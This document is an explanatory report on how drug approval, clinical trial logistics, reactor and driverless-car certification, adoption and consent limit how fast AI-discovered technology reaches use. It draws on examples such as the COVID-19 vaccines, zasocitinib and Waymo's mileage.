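# Regulation, adoption and human consent as limits on deploying AI-discovered technology

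## What stands between a discovery and its use?

AI-discovered technology means medicines, materials, machines and methods that artificial intelligence (AI) systems find or design, with people doing little of the research. Before anyone can use it, public authorities have to decide whether to permit it, inspectors have to check it against safety standards, organisations have to decide whether to buy it, and the people it affects have to decide whether to accept it. These steps take time, and some end in refusal.

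Economists, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies disagree about how much these decisions would delay new technology if AI became superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeded the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including research. Such AI could produce designs much faster than regulators, hospitals, power companies and voters now deal with them. If every decision took as long as it does today, the designs might pile up. If governments shortened the process, or developers took their products to countries with looser requirements, new technology could reach people very fast and with less checking. The subject therefore comes up in both economic growth forecasts and AI safety, where a delay before use also gives people time to find problems.

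### One drug, from design to patient

Suppose a superintelligence designs a drug for heart failure in an afternoon. AI already does a small part of this work. *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, an August 2026 post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a test in which Claude designed protein binders, molecules meant to stick to a chosen protein. It succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. This step comes early in drug design and used to take a specialist weeks or months for each target. Only 22% to 35% of the individual designs bound, and laboratory tests are needed to find out which ones.

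An AI that designs a heart drug in an afternoon has produced only a computer file. A manufacturer has to make enough of the drug to test. Researchers try it on cells and animals, ask permission to give it to people, and run trials on increasingly large groups of patients, which usually takes years. The company sends the results to a regulator, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, which decides whether the drug may go on sale. If the regulator approves it, an insurer or national health service decides whether to pay for it, a hospital committee adds it to the list of drugs the hospital uses, and doctors learn which patients it suits. Finally, a doctor offers it to a patient, who may refuse it because of the side effects or because she does not trust a medicine that no human designed.

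Several of these waits come from human limits, that is, delays or bars that arise from law, institutions or people's choices. There are four to keep apart:

- Approval is a public authority's permission to test, sell or use a product. The heart drug needs it before the human trials and again before sale.
- Certification is a formal finding that a design or machine meets a safety standard. The drug meets something like it at the factory, where inspectors examine the production line, but it weighs far more on reactors, aircraft and driverless cars.
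- Institutional uptake is the work of buying a permitted product and fitting it into an organisation. One hospital's decision to use the drug is adoption, and the spread of such decisions through society is diffusion.
- Consent is agreement by those affected. A patient gives it individually. A community that votes on a reactor next door gives or withholds it collectively.

Other waits are physical. Cells divide at their own rate, and nobody can learn in six months whether a drug prevents deaths over five years. A rough way to tell the two kinds of wait apart is to imagine that every official, buyer and patient said yes at once, and to count any wait that remains as physical.

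The test is easy to apply to some delays but harder to apply to trials, whose length depends on both biology and human decisions. Biology determines how long a failing heart takes to respond, but people decide how sure a regulator needs to be, and so how many patients the company must enrol and follow. The approval of the first COVID-19 vaccines includes a clearer case of human delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the FDA's key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the final trial results were announced. They suspect the cause was a rule requiring the agency to give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. None of the delay was biological, though the rule can explain only part of it, because FDA staff also had data to review that month.

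### The arithmetic of stages in series

Suppose, in round numbers, that the heart drug takes five years to discover, seven to get through trials and approval, and three to come into ordinary use, for a total of 15 years. If the superintelligence cut discovery to an afternoon, the total would fall to 10 years. Making research thousands of times faster would get the drug to patients only 1.5 times as fast.

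Engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a share *p* of the total time, and somebody makes that stage *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at one third, the overall speedup approaches 1.5 as *s* grows. Once *s* is large, a more capable AI makes almost no difference, because almost no discovery time is left to save. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies the same rule to the stages of a research project. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's timeline, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Experiments and peer review still take as long as before, and revisions during review can take years.

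A tenfold speed-up of the heart drug would mean 18 months from start to finish. Even with instant discovery, the ten years of trials, approval and uptake would have to shrink by 85%. But the case for slow progress rests on the assumption that AI helps only with discovery, and there is no reason to assume that. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that reads health records to find people who qualify for a trial, which could ease the recruitment delays that now hold up many trials. A better-designed drug might also need fewer attempts before one works. How far AI can shorten the later stages is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between paperwork and trials that must wait to see whether patients develop heart failure.

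### Fixed delays and capacity limits

The fall from 15 years to 10 measures the time a single drug takes but not how many drugs are in development, which may matter more for society as a whole.

Suppose researchers now send 50 promising drugs a year into testing, and each drug then spends ten years on trials, approval and uptake. Suppose AI raises the 50 to 500. If the delay stays fixed at ten years for each drug, patients notice no change for a decade. After that, they get 500 new drugs a year, and medicine advances ten times as fast as before.

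Now suppose instead that the trial sites, reviewers and hospital committees can together handle 60 drugs a year. This is a capacity limit, a ceiling on how many products can get through in a given time. Discovery has increased tenfold, to 500 drugs a year, but patients get only 60 of them, a fifth more than before. The other 440 join a queue. After ten years 4,400 drugs are waiting, and one that joins at the back will take more than 70 years to reach the front.

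The same ten years can therefore mean two very different futures, so predicting a rule's effect requires knowing whether it creates a fixed delay or a capacity limit. A notice period is a fixed delay, because the same 15 days can run for a hundred products at once. A staff of toxicologists is a capacity limit, at least until the agency hires more or lets AI do some of the reading. Most real procedures combine both kinds of limit.

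A queue does less harm if somebody picks well from it. Many of the 500 drugs might treat the same few conditions, and if the 60 that get through are the best, patients lose much less than seven eighths of the benefit. A fixed delay does more harm when designers need to see how one invention worked in people before they can start on the next. If the good heart drug is the third generation, the three ten-year waits add up to thirty years, even if each design takes only an afternoon.

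### Signs of a queue in the laboratories

Something like a queue is already forming, so far mostly inside science, well before regulators are involved. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

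*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of the scientists who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output.

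Amdahl's law predicts this result, but the survey should be treated cautiously as evidence about human limits. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they estimated their own hours. Nobody measured the quality of the untested hypotheses; in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says only that they seem worth considering. Most importantly, the bottleneck these scientists describe is largely physical, a shortage of experiments rather than permits. The survey supports the general claim that speeding up one stage moves the bottleneck to a later one, but it leaves open whether regulators, buyers and patients will be the final bottleneck.

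Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, which need no laboratory. Yet 98% of the scientists who answered their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These findings are compatible because some fields need no laboratory. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* credits such automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. By contrast, a predicted protein has to be tested in a living system before anyone knows what it does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest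 question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

A laboratory's practical problem is deciding which ideas to test first. Codreanu told Gamble that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value, though someone still has to decide how to weigh an easy, dull experiment against an expensive one that might matter. He also expects clinical testing and expert judgement to keep needing people in the short and medium term, even if the models get very good.

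### What intelligence cannot hurry

The best-known attempt to sort all these obstacles comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has an obvious interest in what AI can achieve. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, imagines AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He borrows a question from economics. An air force short of planes gains nothing from more pilots, so what would a world with plenty of intelligence be short of? His list has five entries:

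1. The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machinery react at a certain pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
2. The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, and even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in them than people do.
4. "Constraints from humans". Here he puts the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's unwillingness to change their habits, and the behaviour of governments. He names nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as inventions that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back.
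5. Physical laws, such as the speed of light.

Amodei argues that these limits severely restrict what intelligence can do at first, but that over time it "increasingly routes around" most of them, though not physical laws. For the human constraints, he suggests that AI could help improve the trial system, help create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or improve the science until trials on people become cheaper or less necessary. Improving the trial system is removal, a lawful change that ends or loosens a limit. Running the trial in a new jurisdiction is bypass, which means reaching use without meeting a limit that stays in force elsewhere. Better laboratory models of the human body would leave the law unchanged and give the regulator better evidence.

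His forecast for medicine is 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which assumes that most delays are fixed in length. He says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes an enormous study. Drugs that work very well get through faster. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been defensible. A decade is enough if each drug takes about a year from start to finish, thousands can go through at the same time, and designers need only a few tries. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments can't start until others finish.

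Amodei's argument is weakest in its claim that drugs can move through the system "side by side". The vaccines were a handful of products that every government wanted at once, in an emergency, whereas thousands of drugs for ordinary diseases would compete for the same reviewers and volunteers. His argument depends on the system's capacity growing with the number of drugs, and the vaccine example does not show that it would. He has a fair point that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally get used once they are approved, but this also means that medicine may be a poor guide to reactors or supersonic aircraft.

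*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave more weight than Amodei had to human imperfections and present legal and institutional constraints. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply a reason to do so, writing that when technology speeds up and people don't, the effect is the same as slowing the people down. They ask the reader to imagine the technical change of 1925 to 2025 happening at its actual pace, but with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Legislatures, juries and advisory committees would still have to understand each new thing before ruling on it. AI advisers could help them, but would not remove a committee's obligation to give 15 days' notice.

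### When, or whether

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture bears on whether human limits can do more than delay a technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He argues that if one route to a capability is blocked or neglected, either researchers will reach it by another, or general progress will make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

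He presents this as a conjecture and says how it could be false. Some capability might be so hard to reach that even endless effort would fail. Or people might be able to develop one but never do, although research elsewhere continues. Only an unusual human limit could cause that second outcome, because it would have to hold in every country, against every alternative route, for as long as science goes on. A national ban on a gene therapy only changes who develops the therapy and in which decade. Human limits therefore affect when a technology arrives more than whether it does.

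Bostrom himself notes, though, that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it. Approval, uptake and consent mainly affect use. To conclude that patients will take a drug because humanity will be able to make it, one must also assume that someone somewhere with the power to say yes will want it. That is a safe assumption for a heart drug. It is much less safe for a technology that a whole population has to live with once anyone uses it, and refusal of such a technology might last for generations.

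The conjecture also doesn't predict when any technology will arrive. A patient who dies in the ninth year of a ten-year delay gets no benefit from the drug. Delay also changes the order in which technologies arrive, and Bostrom lists that order, along with the legal and cultural setting, among the factors that may affect the results of technology. Software that needs nobody's permission can be in use the day after an AI writes it, years before a drug that the same AI designed on the same day.

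## Why does a new medicine take years to approve?

The imaginary heart drug spent seven years in trials and approval, slightly less than a real one needs. In *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022) timed 405 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, using the agency's review documents. The median drug took 8.3 years from its first test in a person to approval. The fastest took 984 days, and some took more than 20 years.

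AI has not shortened the path to approval so far. *Accelerating Drug Development*, by Smith, Hart and colleagues at the health data company IQVIA, found that it took a median of about eight years for drugs first approved between 2020 and 2024, excluding COVID-19 products. IQVIA's broader measure, which covers the whole development programme, rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 years in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

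A new medicine takes years to approve mainly because companies need most of a decade to collect the evidence the rules require. They spend much less time waiting for officials to answer, since the FDA's own deadlines add up to about a year.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

In 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. It harmed embryos, and around 10,000 babies in dozens of countries were born with missing or malformed limbs. The United States largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company seeking to sell it there for better safety data. At the time, US law let a drug go on sale if the FDA did not object by a deadline, and its maker had to show only that it was safe.

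In 1962, Congress began requiring the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug and evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works. Although thalidomide was a safety disaster, the effectiveness requirement is the part of the law that takes up the most time today. A common side effect can show up within weeks in a few dozen volunteers. To show that a drug works, researchers usually have to compare hundreds or thousands of patients, because many people get better or worse whatever they take. The requirement also helps protect patients from the side effects of drugs that don't work.

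The 1962 law can't be the whole explanation for the rising cost of new drugs, although critics often blame it. According to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a 2026 review, the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold. It has halved roughly every nine years since 1950, so the decline began 12 years before the law.

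### The path, step by step

A company first tests the drug on cells and animals. Regulators normally want toxicity studies in two species. For a drug that people will take for years, the longest studies usually last six months in rodents and nine months in a larger animal such as a dog. Regulators decide how long to look for harm, though how fast it appears depends on biology. Companies can run the long studies alongside early human trials, so they do not always cause a delay.

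To begin human trials in the United States, a company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to review them and rarely blocks a trial. An ethics committee must also agree. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), recommends Australia's Clinical Trial Notification scheme as a model. There, an ethics committee reviews most early trials and the regulator only receives notice, though it can inspect or stop a trial. In informal interviews, industry leaders told Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a campaign for faster trials, that Australian sites start giving patients drugs in about half the time American sites take. Because the FDA has only 30 days for its review, much of the difference probably comes from preparing the fuller American application.

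Human trials then usually go through three phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, an undated guide to clinical research, gives the usual size, length and pass rate of each. The software vendor IntuitionLabs has newer pass rates but is a less authoritative source.

| Step | People | Usual length | Share that moves on: FDA | Share that moves on: IntuitionLabs | What mostly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
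| Permission to test | none | 30 days | most | not given | rules |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | several months | 70% | 47% | biology and caution |
| Phase 2 | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | 33% | 28% | recruitment and biology |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | 55% | recruitment and follow-up |
| Review | none | 6 or 10 months | not given | not given | rules |

The two sets of pass rates differ most for Phase 3. Teslo's figure is 57.8%, which supports the higher of the two rates. Either set implies that only six or seven drugs in a hundred get through all three phases, below the usual estimate of ten.

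In Phase 1, researchers start with a small dose, watch for side effects and raise the dose for the next group. Healthy volunteers are fairly easy to find, so the pace depends on how the body handles the drug and how cautious the researchers are. In Phase 2, researchers look for signs of benefit in people who have the disease, and most failures happen in this phase. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group.

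Much of the time spent on Phase 3 goes to logistics rather than biology. Tufts University researchers found that an average of 211 days passed between approval of a Phase 3 plan and the first patient's visit in 2016–2021, up from 163 days in 2011–2015, CenterWatch reported. During this time companies sign contracts with hospitals, train staff and satisfy ethics committees. Recruitment comes next, and it took 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Running a pivotal trial, the kind a company relies on for approval, took an average of 854 days, according to an earlier Tufts estimate in CenterWatch's *Trend of Longer Trial Timelines is Likely to Continue*.

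Companies also take time between trials to study the results, raise money and decide whether to continue. IQVIA (2025) found that these gaps added 17 months to a typical programme in 2024, down from a pandemic peak of 32 months. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

The FDA's review comes last, with a target of ten months, or six for a priority drug. Brown and colleagues found that drugs that failed to win approval in the first round spent an average of 829 extra days in review. They also worked out the cost of a delay from the price of vouchers that entitle a drug to the shorter review, which companies can buy and sell. These vouchers have sold for $100 million or more and save about 120 days, which comes to nearly $1 million a day.

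The gaps between trials, one round of recruitment and a standard review add up to more than three and a half years that are not mainly spent waiting for a drug to act. The true total is probably higher, since a drug has to recruit for several trials. Only the review and the 30-day wait are direct regulatory delays. Recruitment is also a human limit, but an official could not simply waive it, because clinics must agree to take part and patients must consent.

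### Would better drugs need smaller trials?

Amodei attributes much of the delay to weak drugs. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to produce drugs with larger effects and fewer safety problems, which would allow smaller, cheaper trials and qualify for faster approval. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials might take one year.

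Teslo objects that this confuses a trial's success rate with the time it takes to produce the data. AI might raise the chance that a drug proves safe and effective in people from 10% to 90%, but clinics would still have to recruit patients, ship the drug and wait for results.

A standard rule of thumb shows how much a larger effect could save. Suppose a trial compares the average result in two equal groups, such as the blood pressure of people on a drug and people on a placebo. Let *d* be the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual patients vary. The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is then about

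*n* = 16 / *d*².

The 16 is a rounding of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A trial of a weak drug with *d* = 0.2 needs 400 people per arm, while a trial of a drug with an effect four times as large, *d* = 0.8, needs 25.

Amodei is therefore right about trial size, but trial length shrinks much less. Suppose clinics recruit 40 patients a month and follow each for a year. The weak drug's trial needs 800 people, so recruitment takes 20 months and the whole trial takes 32. The strong drug's trial needs only 50 people, one-sixteenth as many, but still takes a little over 13 months, about 40% as long.

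Trials also have to be large to detect rare side effects. If none of *n* patients has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. With 25 people on the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in ten could go unseen. Ruling out one that affects one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people, however well the drug works. A regulator might accept more uncertainty about a drug that saves dying patients, but probably not about one for mild eczema.

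Teslo's distinction is a little too sharp, because confidence in a drug can also save time. Companies leave gaps between trials partly because they do not want to pay for a large trial before seeing the results of a small one. A company that was 90% sure of success could prepare the next trial early and build its factory at the same time. Better prediction could remove some of the gaps without a change in the law.

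Amodei also makes proposals that do not depend on drugs having larger effects. He suggests that AI analysis could replace some animal toxicity tests, narrow the range of doses that trials must test, and supply "synthetic" control groups built from existing data, so that companies recruit fewer patients. He wants regulators to set standards for these methods now, and warns that without reform the number of AI-designed drugs would overload the system.

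The fastest real cases support both writers. Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug from Amgen, took about 2.8 years from its first human trial to approval. Smith and colleagues explain that Amgen tested it in patients whose tumours carried one particular mutation and expanded the early trial as soon as the drug seemed to work. Tumours responded in about 36% of patients. The FDA gave it accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit and requires further trials afterwards. Brown and colleagues associate accelerated approval with about three years' less development time. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug from Vertex, took 1,043 days (about 2.9 years) without accelerated approval. Vertex's three earlier approved drugs for the disease had each taken more than 2,000 days.

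Strong effects and experience can evidently shorten the path to approval by years. The fastest case outside the pandemic still took close to three years, and these cases had both effective drugs and results that could be measured quickly.

### Waiting for bones to break

Teslo uses osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, to test whether being able to predict success is enough to get drugs developed. Researchers can reproduce the disease unusually well in rats by removing their ovaries, which makes the rats lose bone much as women do after menopause. Drugs that work in these rats usually work in people, and 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

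Teslo blames the cost of measuring fractures. Even high-risk patients rarely break bones, so Phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. When an existing treatment already prevents many fractures, a new drug also has to show how well it works compared with that treatment.

Larger effects would still help. When researchers count patients who suffer an event instead of comparing averages, each arm needs about

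*n* = 8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who suffer the event without and with the drug. Suppose 3% of untreated patients break a hip within three years. A drug that prevents a fifth of those fractures needs about 11,700 people per arm. One that prevents half needs about 1,560, and one that prevents nine tenths needs only about 350. A superb drug could make the trial more than 30 times smaller.

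But each of those trials still lasts three years. Researchers could shorten the wait by enrolling more people, since 10,000 patients suffer as many fractures in a few months as 1,000 do in several years. A shorter trial works only if the drug acts quickly, and it cannot show whether the bones stay strong or whether harm appears in the fourth year. The problem is worse for ageing, because the outcome that matters may be decades away.

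A surrogate endpoint avoids some of the waiting. It is a measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, used in place of the outcome patients care about because it predicts that outcome. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone mineral density, which a scan can measure long before most patients would have a fracture. Once a regulator qualifies a surrogate for general use, any company can rely on it.

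The effort to qualify bone density took 12 years. Teslo argues that the delay came mainly from scattered trial data, companies' weak incentives to pay for work that would benefit competitors, and a long, opaque regulatory procedure, rather than from the science. If that is right, human limits accounted for most of the 12 years. There was also a scientific reason for caution, because denser bone is not always stronger. In an American trial published in 1990, sodium fluoride raised women's spinal bone density by about a third over four years, but it did not clearly reduce their spinal fractures, and they had more fractures elsewhere.

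Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The FDA accepts short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes discovery cheap but leaves trials as they are, companies may concentrate on diseases where a treatment's effect can be measured quickly and neglect those where it takes longer.

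Amodei and Teslo both want better surrogates and think AI could help find them. But as Transformer, a publication on AI, pointed out in August 2026, an AI needs data from people to learn which measurements predict illness, and that data has to come from trials running at today's speed. Teslo therefore wants many more small, early human trials, which would give the models data on how drugs behave in people. A superintelligence might learn far more from each trial than researchers do now, but it would still need data from some patients whose outcomes were already known.

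### How the COVID-19 vaccines took 11 months

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March. Moderna and Pfizer, which was working with the German company BioNTech, both began large trials on 27 July, and the FDA authorised the two vaccines in December.

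The design took days partly because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and learning how to use mRNA. Testing, manufacturing and review then went faster than usual. Companies overlapped the trial phases instead of pausing between them. Pfizer recruited about 43,000 people in less than four months, partly because the public badly wanted a vaccine. Governments financed or ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so factories could start early. FDA staff finished reviewing Pfizer's application in three weeks.

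The agency also used a lower standard of proof. Emergency use authorisation is temporary and requires evidence that a product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval only in August 2021, so the nine months in Amodei's account run from the first human tests to emergency authorisation, which is not available to ordinary drugs.

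The COVID-19 vaccine trials still had to wait for people to receive two doses, three or four weeks apart, and develop immunity. The FDA wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their second dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within weeks. The companies also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. Pfizer's final analysis was based on 170 cases of COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. Although the vaccine was about 95% effective, the trial had to be very large because only a small share of the volunteers fell ill. A severe autumn wave of infections brought the result sooner.

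Amodei suggested that the vaccines should have taken about two months. Two months after the first injection, in mid-May, Moderna had early antibody results from a few dozen volunteers, and nobody had shown that any vaccine prevented illness. Approving a vaccine then would have meant trusting antibodies as a surrogate endpoint. That decision would have turned out to be right, but regulators could not have known that in May.

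A human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus, could have shortened the wait for natural infections. British researchers began the first COVID-19 challenge study in 2021. It did not test a vaccine, and about half of the exposed volunteers became infected. At that rate, the formula for counting events implies that a trial of a vaccine that prevented 95% of infections would need only about ten people per arm, and results would come in weeks.

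Deliberately infecting volunteers would probably have saved three months at most, since the large trials took only about that long to give their first results. Researchers would first have had to prepare a virus for the purpose and find a suitable dose, which took the British team several months. Tests on young, healthy volunteers could not have shown how well a vaccine protected 80-year-olds. Finding rare side effects would still have required giving the vaccine to tens of thousands of people, though a government could have offered it to those at highest risk in the meantime. Factories had also made relatively few doses by the autumn.

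### AI-discovered drugs in late 2026

No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, last checked on 18 November. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda developed. The FDA has accepted it for priority review, and a decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

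Whether AI discovered zasocitinib depends on what counts as discovery. Nimbus used machine learning and physics-based simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a protein that researchers already knew to be a target. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. There is no agreed threshold for calling a drug "AI-discovered", and companies apply the label to drugs for which AI chose the target, designed the molecule or merely improved it.

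Zasocitinib is a good test of the dispute over trial size because its effect is very large. In its two pivotal trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. By the formula for counting events, a trial would need fewer than ten people per arm to detect such a difference. Yet Takeda's Phase 3 evidence covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026).

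Most of those patients were included for other reasons. For a drug meant for long-term use against a condition that is not life-threatening, an international guideline suggests that about 1,500 people take it, including at least 100 for a year. Doctors also need to know whether the benefit lasts, and AJMC (2026) reports that more than 90% of patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60. So a drug with a very large effect that shows within four months will still have taken nearly seven years to go from identification to a decision, and only a small part of that time was needed to see whether it worked.

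Insilico Medicine's rentosertib fits the term "AI-discovered" better, because AI proposed both the target and the molecule. It is being developed to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a small 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. A Phase 3 trial of about 320 people began in China in September 2026.

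AI-discovered drugs seem to do better than other drugs in Phase 1. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above that of comparable programmes without AI. The two groups had about the same success rate in Phase 2, and too few AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase 3 to compare. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, found a similar pattern in an earlier group of drugs, with nearly 90% passing Phase 1 and about 40% passing Phase 2.

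Phase 1 mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug, so these results suggest that AI has helped chemists design safer molecules more than it has helped biologists choose the right targets. Even that is uncertain, because many of the drugs act on well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely. Some AI-discovered drugs have also failed. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial. If drugs pass Phase 1 more often, more of them also enter the larger trials, for which patients are harder to find.

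The timetables of current Phase 3 trials still depend heavily on recruitment. Each patient in the rentosertib trial will take the drug or a placebo for one year, but the trial registry lists October 2029, three years after the first dose, as the expected date for the main results. In January 2026, Generate Biomedicines treated the first patient in its Phase 3 programme for GB-0895, an asthma antibody that the company improved with AI. It needs 1,572 people for two trials and expects to finish enrolling them in the first half of 2028.

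## Why is it slow to certify reactors and driverless cars?

Reactors, aircraft and driverless cars are harder to test than medicines, which drug companies can give to volunteers while counting the side effects. The failures that matter most in these machines are so rare that a test of reasonable length will probably miss them, and those failures could injure people who never agreed to take part, such as neighbours and pedestrians.

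To certify reactors and driverless cars, a public authority sets a standard for how safe they must be. The maker produces evidence that its design meets the standard, and inspectors check that the machine, as built, matches the design. If the machine injures someone anyway, liability law determines who pays.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does most of the checking before an American reactor may run. Madison (2026), in *Full Speed Ahead*, describes the NRC's review of the first Natrium plant, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium that TerraPower is building at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Reviewers concentrated on whether operators can control the reactor and whether the plant can remove its heat and contain its radioactive material. Inspectors then follow the construction. A 1957 law makes reactor owners insure one another against a major accident and caps what they owe.

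American car makers, by contrast, certify their own vehicles. Federal standards cover brakes, lights and airbags, but include no test of how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a car and force a recall once it is on the road. Aircraft fall in between, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each design but lets the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking.

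### How many miles prove a car safe?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it covers *m* miles without a death is about

e^(−*rm*).

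To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as people, testers need a distance at which a car with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. That distance is

*m* = −ln 0.05 / *r* = 3.0 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles.

Drug trials use the same arithmetic to rule out rare side effects. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the required distance, even with no deaths. One death raises that distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, rather than just as safe, takes about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show whether the cars were safe before they went on sale.

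Ten years later one company, Waymo (originally Google's driverless car project), has covered the distance. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from a little over 220 million through March (Quartz, 2026). At that rate of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet must have passed 275 million in the summer.

The record does not quite meet the 2016 test, which required a distance driven without any deaths. Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes, although in both, someone else drove into a Waymo that had stopped or was slowing down. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

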